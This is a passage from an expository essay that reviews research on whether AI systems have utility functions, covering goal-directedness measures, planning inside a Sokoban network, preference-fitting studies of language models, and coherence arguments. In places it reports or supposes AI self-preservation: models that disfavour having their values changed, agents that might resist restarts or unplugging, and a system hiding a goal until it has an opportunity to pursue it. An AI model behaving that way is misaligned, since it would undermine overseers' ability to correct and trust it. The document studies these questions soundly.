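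Claim (b) requires no more than that, provided the fit also holds in new cases. Someone who wants to know whether a robot will resist being unplugged doesn't need to know whether it wants electricity or a full battery, because both predict resistance. Such distinctions matter when they change a prediction about something we care about.

### Goals from a lottery, and tasks from a user

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares how probable a policy is under two methods of generating policies. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy counts as more goal-directed the more probable it is under the second method relative to the first. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell which method produced a policy. If the classifier sees equal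 numbers from each method and gives a policy an 80% chance of having come from the second, that policy scores 0.8/0.2 = 4. A stricter version uses reward functions that reward only a few states, so that a good policy has to look further ahead.

A test of this approach used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. This agrees with Turner's theorems about keeping options open, but it means an agent whose goal is to stay where it is would tend to look aimless.

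Xu and Rivera retrained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) and others from one random token per text, which was meant to resemble a reward given only in a few states. A classifier given the models' internal activity could usually tell the two kinds apart, even on a different set of maths problems. Whether the difference it detected has anything to do with having a goal depends on the analogy between rare tokens and rare rewards, which the experiment didn't test.

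All these measures can mistake a lack of skill for a lack of a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from blocks that it must first measure. If random choices give a height of 10, the model's measuring skills would allow 30 and it actually reaches 25, it scores

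(25 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.75.

A model with little ability can score 1 if it uses all the ability it has. But the user has told the model what to build, so the score measures how fully the model uses its ability on an assigned task. It doesn't show which utility function, if any, describes the model when it has no assigned task.

### A network that plans

Looking inside a system can provide evidence that its behaviour alone does not. The best-studied example is a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Engineers trained the network by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure.

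In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model-free agent had learned to plan anyway. They define a planning agent as one that forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result, and they looked for each of these parts in turn.

Researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict which way the agent would next push a box off a given square from the network's internal activity at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Their combined predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

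The team then watched these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When a promising route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate as it waited.

Finally, they edited the routes. In 200 levels with a short and a long way for the agent to walk, they added activity that stood for "never step here" along the short way and "go this way" at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits of the same size. For routes along which the agent pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. These edits show that the routes help to control what the agent does, which a probe alone could not show because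 it might pick up information that the network never uses.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar network in more detail. The network stores its plan in 59 groups of units, called path channels. High activity in a "right" channel at a square means that a box there will go right. Some connections extend a path one square at a time, and negative activity at an obstacle spreads back along a path and erases it. When two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Clearing the path channels' memory at each step cut the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

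Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers predict the effects of changing it. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and longer paths tended to fade before they were complete. The researchers therefore multiplied the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level.

### A plan without a price for time

Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the activity in the path channels resembles a value function, a score for how good each move is. They present the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. There is strong evidence that the network reasons internally, but much weaker evidence that it has a utility function.

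The network lost 0.1 points for each step in training, so an obvious utility function to fit would be "boxes on targets, minus 0.1 per step". This function correctly predicts that the network will usually take a short route over a long one. But the path channels don't record how long a route is. The network extends all its candidate paths at about the same speed, so a short path usually joins a box to a target first and suppresses the others. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes, which knowing the mechanism lets us predict, although the fitted utility function predicts the shorter one.

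The network also has a slight bias towards some directions, which settles ties between equally good paths. The utility function could easily include a small bonus for moving down, but it would then start to describe how the network works rather than its goal.

So a system can search for good plans without containing a utility function that ranks whole outcomes. The utility function is still a good short summary of the network's behaviour on ordinary levels, which satisfies claim (b), but it fails where someone has interfered with the race between the paths. Claim (c) would require part of the network to score outcomes, and those scores to be used in choosing between them. The path channels do something like this for individual moves, but neither team found a score for the finished puzzle that determines which plan the network chooses.

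If such a score exists, changing it should make the network pursue a different goal with the same skills and the same map. For example, it might start pushing boxes into corners, using sensible routes on boards it had never seen. By contrast, editing a route changes what the agent does next, and editing the network's record of where the targets are would change its beliefs.

### Wrong map or wrong goal?

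Internal evidence can also help in cases like Levine's pizza drone, where we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the system has a bad map or a harmful goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to move one step at a time through a maze presented as text to reach a goal square, then compared its moves with the best possible ones.

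The model did worse on larger and more cluttered mazes, as any limited agent would, but its performance did not change when the researchers rotated a maze, reflected it, or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and got through. This behaviour fits a simple utility function that gives a point for reaching the goal square.

With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were steps towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

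The model may give keys a small value of their own, or it may have a habit of treating any key in a maze as part of the puzzle. Both descriptions are short and both fit. Moving the key further and further off the route might distinguish them. If the key has a fixed value, the model should take up to a certain number of extra steps to get it, and that number should be about the same in other mazes.

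Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were coarse but roughly preserved the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. If a move is wrong on the real map but right on the model's own map, we have some reason to attribute the mistake to the map rather than to a hidden goal. The timing of the measurement matters, because the model's activity held more information about the layout and moves several steps ahead before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

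Probes can also be misleading. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes of the Sokoban network had relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Edits based on those probes changed the agent's own movements as intended in only 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% for edits to the path channels.

### Evidence from weak to strong

Here are the main kinds of evidence that a system has a simple utility function, from weakest to strongest:

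1. **Some utility function fits its past choices.** This is true of every system, including the twitching robot.
2. **A short function that doesn't mention the system's own actions fits its past choices better than guessing and better than a rule of similar length.** The triangle that went straight to a balloon meets this standard. So might a vacuum cleaner that would collide with the first chair in its way.
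3. **Probes find information about a goal or a plan inside the system.** The system may not use this information.
4. **The function, fixed in advance, predicts choices in new situations where a rival description predicts something else.** This is direct evidence for claim (b), and it is stronger the more the new situations resemble the ones we are worried about. Success with chairs says little about what a robot will do when someone tries to unplug it.
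5. **Changing a plan inside the system changes its behaviour as predicted.** The Sokoban experiments reach this level. They establish planning, which makes a goal more likely, but they don't show what the system would trade for what.
6. **Changing a part that scores outcomes changes what the system pursues, in new situations and without loss of skill.** This would support claim (c), and claim (b) too if the score has a short description.

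## What the choices and errors of language models show

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in a maze and told it which square to reach, so its moves showed how well it pursued a goal it had been given. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what language models prefer when nobody has assigned them a task.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, to record how often the model chose each outcome. They tested 23 models,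 the most capable of which are now several generations old.

They summarised the answers with a random-utility model. It treats the language model as if, at every comparison, it drew a fresh utility for each outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then chose the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1/2. The formula gives Φ(1) = 0.84, so the language model should choose the kayak about 84 times in 100.

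The fit uses 500 means and 500 variances to describe preferences across all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes. It predicted choices better for more capable language models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss.

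This result tests claim (a), that some utility function fits. The researchers fixed the outcomes in advance, so circular choices could have ruled out every utility function over them, as they did for the agent that paid pennies for snacks. The largest models nearly passed. The result gives only limited support to claim (b), that a simple utility function predicts behaviour in new situations. The fitted function predicted choices that the researchers had set aside, but it is a table of 500 means and can't predict choices involving outcomes outside the table.

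Larger models also chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign that their preferences were becoming complete. But a model limited to answering "A" or "B" can't answer that it has no view. To tell indifference from a gap in its preferences, we would need a test like the one with the egg and the extra dollar.

### Gambles, means and exchange rates

The random-utility model estimates the spacing between utilities from how often a language model's choice changes when the same comparison is repeated, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from choices between gambles. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the two methods agree. They found that the gap between the fitted utility of a gamble and the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes was smaller in more capable models.

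The error also shrank in more capable models when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be the average of the utilities for each possible Democratic winner, weighted by their chances. These are the study's best tests of *expected* utility, since a model that only ranked outcomes consistently would pass the test for circular preferences. The results show a trend towards the expected utility rule, but some error remained.

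The team also looked for signs that models value some things as means to others. It wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. Suppose one start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starts should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern more closely than those of smaller models. The fit was much worse when the team substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

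A harder test of claim (b) used questions without a list of options, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility in just over 60% of such cases. The fitted utilities therefore also predict answers in this new format, but with many errors.

Shorter utility functions worked when outcomes differed only in amount. For N units of some good, the researchers fitted the curve

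U(N) = a × ln N + b,

which needs two numbers per good and often fitted very well. On this curve, going from 10 lives saved to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Comparing the curves gives exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such a preference if someone asks directly. These curves are the nearest thing in the study to a utility function that someone could write down, but they cover one kind of choice at a time.

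Some of the fitted preferences resemble those that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their preferences had reversed, especially when the original preference was strong. They also assigned low utility to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues say that the result on reversed preferences does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

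To examine claim (c), that the system contains a utility function and uses it, the team estimated an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity with simple probes. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted table did. The internal activity therefore contains information about utility, but the probes don't show whether the model uses it.

Researchers retrained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model gave its highest-utility answer to 36.6% of open questions before retraining and to 30.0% afterwards, when measured by its new utilities. Its open answers thus seem to have moved with its stated preferences. But the training changed the whole network, so the result can't show that one part of it scores outcomes.

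### Seven languages and the letter A

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted utilities depended on how the questions were worded. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, in different phrasings and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B". They also put long software logs before the questions. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with each other in every case.

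A model's rankings of hundreds of outcomes can correlate strongly across different wordings even if many closely ranked outcomes switch places. The model will rank a new kayak above an asteroid impact under almost any wording, and large differences like this dominate the correlation. The correlation is therefore better evidence that the overall ranking is stable than that any particular close choice is.

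The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers averaged over both orders, so that always answering "A" counted as an even split between the two outcomes, and the fitted utilities then predicted other choices better. They concluded that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. But averaging would produce the same improvement if the models just had a habit of choosing one letter when their preferences were weak, and it might do so if their preferences had gaps.

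Averaging over the order of the options is a reasonable way to measure a model's preferences. It is less helpful for predicting what the model will do, because a model in use normally gets the options in only one order. Order effects can also look like evidence for a theory, as they did at first in the shutdown experiments of Cullen and colleagues.

### A hundred ladders

We would expect someone who prefers a good generator to a bicycle to prefer an excellent generator to the bicycle as well. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models for this kind of consistency. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. After people had revised the results and another model had checked the order, 100 ladders remained, each with seven versions of an outcome ranked from worst to best.

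Each model then chose between each rung and the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven rungs over one unrelated outcome. The main score is the share of curves that never fall from one rung to the next. A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 45%.

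| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The full GPT-5.4 model did worse than the smaller Mini version, both with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller and older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. So the steady improvement with size that Mazeika and colleagues found did not appear here. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM's.

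The models nearly always chose the better of two rungs when both came from the same ladder. GPT-5.4 did so 99% of the time. Yet it might choose the good generator over the bicycle more often than it chose the excellent generator over the same bicycle. A random-utility model of the kind Mazeika and colleagues fitted cannot account for a large, repeatable reversal like that if it assigns the excellent generator a much higher utility than the good one and gives every outcome a similar variance.

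The score is strict, however. Suppose a chooser's true chance of choosing a rung is 40%, and 50% for the next. With 20 independent trials at each, the second observed rate would be lower than the first about a fifth of the time by chance alone, and a curve has six such steps. Ajayi and colleagues used the models' least random setting, which should reduce this problem.

The score also counts flat curves as passes, because they never fall. A flat curve can be sensible if no generator, however good, is worth as much as ending a war, but it gives little evidence of whether the model responds to improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, yet only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any model.

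Less strict tests gave more favourable results. The best-fitting curve that never changed direction explained 93% of the variation in an average model's choices. The researchers also trained a simple formula to predict choices from the rung and the rival outcome, using 80% of the comparisons, and tested it on the rest. Given one case where the model chose the ladder outcome and one where it didn't, the formula ranked them correctly 91.8% of the time. With shuffled rung labels, the figure was 66.4%.

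The evidence on claim (b) is mixed. The fitted preferences usually predict which way a model's choices will move when an outcome improves, but they don't reliably predict each step. The researchers built the ladders to vary quality and severity, not number, so the results don't test the logarithmic curves for lives or money. The differences between topics are also uncertain at the extremes, since religion has only one ladder.

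### Offering models what they prefer

A model gives up nothing by choosing an outcome in a questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether the preferences shown in such choices would also affect how well a model worked. They fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were either policies or numbers of lives saved, with the lives being those of people from different countries and religions or of different animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

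Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese into English. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a named outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing which outcome was attached to each.

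In 8,400 comparisons, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time once ties were excluded, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Other changes to the instructions did have an effect:

| Change to the instructions | How often the changed version won | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome in place of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 50% |
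| An appeal to work hard because the competition matters | 76.8% | 50% |
| "World-class" in place of "skilled" as a description of the writer | 61.2% | 50% |
| A harmful outcome in place of no outcome | 40.5% | 50% |

Appealing to the models to work hard reliably improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it.

The first row is weaker evidence against utility maximisation than it seems. If better work raises the chance p of winning, the writer's expected utility is

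p × U(the outcome) + (1 − p) × U(no funding).

Expected utility rises with p whenever the outcome is better than no funding. A maximiser whose utility doesn't depend on effort should therefore do its best for both outcomes, even if it much prefers one. Saving lives in a country near the bottom of the ranking may still be far better than saving none. Only a maximiser whose utility falls with effort would keep its best work for the outcomes it likes most.

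The second row fills much of this gap. Both versions of the experiment offered funding for treatment at a children's hospital. A model that aimed to get the hospital the money, with no penalty for effort, should already have been writing as well as it could, but brief encouragement improved its work considerably. The encouragement may have indicated what kind of writing the judges wanted. If it did not, the results fit neither a maximiser with no penalty for effort nor one that has such a penalty and adjusts its effort to the size of the prize.

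A model may also not believe that the sponsor exists. But it doesn't simply ignore the offer, since its work got worse when winning would support something harmful. A trained reluctance to help with harm could explain this even if the model has no general ranking of outcomes.

These results count against claim (b) for one important kind of new situation. A utility function that predicted about 94% of a model's stated choices was almost no help in predicting the quality of its work. The results also make claim (c) less likely for the fitted utilities, because a model that used them while writing should have treated the prizes differently under at least some conditions. Preferences may still matter for other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman mention a related 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which preferences did predict what models advised about donations and which requests they refused.

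### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model might also reveal an unintended goal through its mistakes. If it keeps failing in the same way, it may be aiming at something else, whereas if it fails differently each time, its mistakes serve no single goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by asking models the same questions at least 30 times. They split the average error into a consistent part (bias) and a random part (variance):

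error = bias² + variance.

They called the share of the total error that is random "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a model passes a coding task's only test on 60% of its attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the target is 1 and the mean squared error is 0.4. The model's average score is 0.6, which misses the target by 0.4, so bias² is 0.16. The remaining 0.24 is variance, and its share of the error is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. For tests like this, that share is the chance that the model would pass on another attempt, given that it has just failed.

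The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks ranged from science questions to repairing software. In every setting, the random share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because hard questions need more reasoning, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a higher random share, although their accuracy was about the same. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, which makes it hard to predict how it would react to shutdown.

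A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced the random share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. An agent can't average its actions this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and on easy questions a smaller share of those errors was random. On the hardest questions the random share rose with size, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their consistent error fell faster than their random error, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards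 it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They made an exception for systems trained on the wrong objective. Their tasks had clear right answers, but a more capable system trained on the wrong objective may make consistent errors because it learns that objective well.

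A writer who posts as RobertM objected, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the measure depends only on what share of the error is random, not on how much error there is. In the coding example, a model that passes the test 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99, while one that never passes has 0, yet in ordinary English we would call the first model more coherent. Similarly, as MacDermott's mouse gets better at finding the cheese, its goal-directedness score rises and so does the random share of its errors.

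RobertM also thought the paper had stressed the wrong results about model size, since coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He defended the narrower conclusion that errors do not consistently become less random as models become more capable. He also argued that a model with mostly random errors is safer in one respect, because any bad behaviour is less likely to follow the same plan across many copies and long periods. Another co-author agreed, in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

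The finding about reasoning length also has a rival explanation. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a long argument can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

The study bears on claim (b) only for unintended goals. Errors that are mostly random are evidence against a second, hidden objective that explains the failures on these tasks. They don't show whether a simple utility function explains the successes, which make up most of a capable model's behaviour. A system that hid a different goal until it had an opportunity to pursue it might also make no consistent errors in tests like these.

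### Can a next-word predictor have stable preferences?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no experiment will find a language model with fully consistent preferences, because of how these models produce text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system outputs either the most probable word or a random one drawn according to those probabilities. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, imagines asking such a model to choose between pairs of the options A, B and C when its probabilities reflect uncertainty about which ranking to express:

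| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

Two of the rankings put A above B, and their probabilities add up to 0.6, so the model's most probable answer is A. The probabilities also add up to 0.6 for B over C (0.4 + 0.2) and for C over A (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2). If the model always gives its most probable answer, its preferences are circular and a money pump can exploit it. This happens for the same reason as in Bales's company board, with probabilities in place of votes.

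Beliefs have the same problem. Suppose two events, A and B, can't both happen. The model puts a probability of 0.4 on the view that A has a 30% chance and B has 40%, 0.3 on the view that A has 10% and B has 20%, and 0.3 on the view that A has 20% and B has 10%. Its most probable answers are 30% for A and 40% for B. But "A or B" has a 30% chance on both of the last two views, which have a combined probability of 0.6, so its most probable answer for "A or B" is 30%. If bets pay $100, it will buy one on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, and it loses $40 whatever happens.

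If the argument succeeds, it rules out even claim (a) for a model's choices among fixed options. But it needs a particular pattern of uncertainty, like the one in the table. Goldstein thinks it is enough for the model's probabilities to respect the meaning of the questions and be spread over enough different rankings. The random-utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted is a counterexample. It spreads probability over every possible ranking, but it chooses x over y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean utility. A language model that matched it and always gave its most probable answer would therefore follow the order of the means, and its choices would never form a circle. Mazeika and colleagues found a low rate of circles, which suggests that the required pattern is uncommon in large models.

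Inconsistent preferences are easier to find in a model that picks its words at random. If three outcomes are nearly tied and the model compares each pair in a separate question, its answers will form a cycle about a quarter of the time, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The model might still refuse to pay for each swap, since even a small price may settle a near tie.

Goldstein allows for an exception when all the questions come in one conversation. The model can then see its earlier choices and make its later answers consistent with them. He compares this to resolute choice, which was also Gustafsson's name for Thornley's rule. On this view, preferences persist within a single conversation, but the next conversation may produce different ones.

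The exception covers much of what newer systems do. A model that reasons before it answers can write down the options, compare their expected values and check the result against its earlier choices. Its final answer will mostly follow from what it has written, so most of the uncertainty is in the reasoning, which may differ between runs. The ladder experiments suggest that reasoning often makes choices more orderly, while Hägele and colleagues found that longer attempts vary more. Neither set of experiments offered a model a series of trades.

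An agent can also protect itself from a money pump by keeping records. If a company runs thousands of short-lived copies of a model with Goldstein's circular preferences, three copies could each pay for one swap and leave the company with what it started with, minus the payments. If the copies share a ledger, the third can see the earlier swaps and refuse to make its own. The money-pump argument therefore applies best to copies that act separately and share no records, and least to long-running agents, which are the subject of most predictions about risk.

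Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to drain the resources of AI systems that turned against them, even if the systems knew about the trick. This would work only if nothing in a system's context let it act on that knowledge.

He also considers claim (c), that a network might contain consistent beliefs and desires that its answers don't reveal. He answers that the internal probabilities found so far select words by how likely they are, without any contribution from desires, so they don't guide action as beliefs do. He accepts that a network could in principle contain a utility function that controls its word probabilities. Training that rewards results might also put nearly all the probability on one action, leaving little of the uncertainty his argument depends on.

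The exception for single conversations also raises a concern about restarts. An agent whose preferences form during a conversation can't expect a fresh copy to share them, even one with an identical network. Goldstein points out that such an agent may have a reason to resist being restarted, whereas an agent whose preferences were fixed in the network could expect its successor to pursue the same goals.

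## Whether training pushes AI systems towards a simple utility function

Further training might give AI systems a simple utility function even if today's language models have none. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah distinguished two reasons to expect this. He rejected the first, that intelligence alone implies goals, because a system could predict the future very well and still ignore its predictions when it acts. The second, which he took more seriously, is based on facts about the people and processes that produce AI systems.

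Training could give an AI system a goal about how the world is long after its work ends, or make its choices fit a utility function short enough to write down. It could also just make the system good at whatever task it receives, which requires neither a lasting goal nor a short utility function.

### Why an inconsistent agent might reform

For Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, the fact that some utility function fits any behaviour shows only that coherence arguments make no behaviour impossible. They could still make some behaviour much more likely, and Grace suggested three routes:

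- An agent notices that its preferences conflict and changes them.
- Designers, or a training process that rewards success, favour more coherent versions of the agent.
- Coherent agents do better than incoherent ones when they compete.

Grace focused on self-reform and expected the other routes to work similarly. Suppose an assistant signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, more than the original price, and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and plenty of money, but weighs these differently at each offer, it has a reason to change itself. It may have no such reason if it just likes agreeing to things.

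Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the arguing couple to settle the matter eventually and drive off.

Grace guesses that reform usually leaves an agent's preferences close to where they started, though in principle it could lead anywhere. An agent that will trade a red ball for anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones will more likely settle on 12 than come to want one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated to balls. Reform also makes the agent waste less, so it pushes harder towards what it wants. Before reform, it is like two people who keep taking turns at the wheel to drive to different places, and so don't get far in any direction. AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things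 such as money, points and clicks, so Grace expects reform to make them pursue those things more shrewdly, and only rarely to give them an unrelated goal such as twitching.

This gives some support to claim (b), that a simple utility function predicts new behaviour, since a fixed price is simpler than a shifting one. It doesn't favour goals about final states. An agent that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days is already consistent, so it has no reason of its own to change. But its owner might object. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have done worse than they could have. Designers can therefore remove whims that an agent reforming itself would keep, but they do so because the whims conflict with the designers' preferences.

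Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is. People still give inconsistent answers about Allais's tickets after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although computers may change much faster. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent will reform itself only if it detects the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Even then, it may find an easier solution. A commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that an agent that keeps falling for one trick could just learn to avoid it.

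It is also hard to explain why an incoherent agent should treat the loss as a reason to change. Suppose an agent considers an apple exactly as good as $1 and also as good as $2. It swaps $2 for an apple and the apple for $1. It has lost a dollar, but it thought both swaps were fair, and by its own valuations $1 is as good as $2. The same inconsistency affects everything else it can trade. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth one apple at one exchange rate and two apples at the other. The agent can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more so. People don't seem to treat everything as equally good, and they often become more consistent with time, so something other than the logic of their preferences must be causing the change.

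Pressure from a training process avoids this difficulty, so the argument from designers and training is stronger than the argument from self-reform. We would have evidence against self-reform if we found a capable system that could inspect and edit its own preferences and knew that some of them were circular, but left them alone or made them worse.

Shah and Grace found in the comments on the AI Impacts essay that they disagreed less than they had thought. Shah accepted that an agent with weak goals has some reason to develop stronger ones. He had meant to dispute the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all, and he doubted, for example, that GPT-3 cared about anything. Grace described a force that pulls agents towards stronger goals but probably vanishes for systems with no goals.

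Richard Ngo made a different objection, that utility is a clear idea in some formal models but nobody understands well how it connects to real agents. He compared it to health points in video games, where characters die when their points run out. We could prove theorems about such games, for instance that more health points are always better, and real people have something similar, since enough damage kills them. But a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would be ignoring cells, tissues and metabolism. Another commenter replied that a reliable health score would still greatly help in deciding which patients to treat first. Both can be right, because a utility function might predict what a system does, as claim (b) requires, and still be a poor guide to how the system works inside, which is the subject of claim (c).

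### Demand for systems that get results

Shah discussed the economic argument in his next essay, in January 2019. People have goals and will pay for systems that help achieve them. Systems that search for ways to reach a goal can also find methods that no person has thought of, as the Go program AlphaGo did with its famous 37th move in one game.

But the demand is for results from the person and the machine together. Someone could choose the machine's task each morning and let it plan only as far as the evening. The machine would then have no long-term goal, though Shah didn't think this would necessarily be safe. This arrangement is harder to maintain when the machine is far more capable than the person, because letting the machine make nearly all the decisions then brings better results.

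In a later discussion, Shah gave Google Maps as an example of software that plans without seeking resources or trying to survive. Vanessa Kosoy replied that Google Maps searches only a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a system that learns about the world in general will discover that resources help with almost any plan. Kosoy also thought it made little difference whether a person or the machine carries out the plan, since a person who follows instructions they can't understand is an extension of the machine. This is a good reason to worry about the plans, but it doesn't show that the system would aim to keep the resources once the user's problem was solved.

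Another option is to train a system to imitate people. Wei Dai objected that an imitator has to predict what a goal-directed person would do in new situations, which it can hardly do without reasoning towards goals itself. Shah still saw a difference between reasoning towards a user's goal and having that goal oneself. For example, if a user who wanted a trip to Rome decides to stay at home, a good assistant stops planning the trip. Getting to Rome was never the assistant's own goal, so it has no reason to stop the user from changing the plan.

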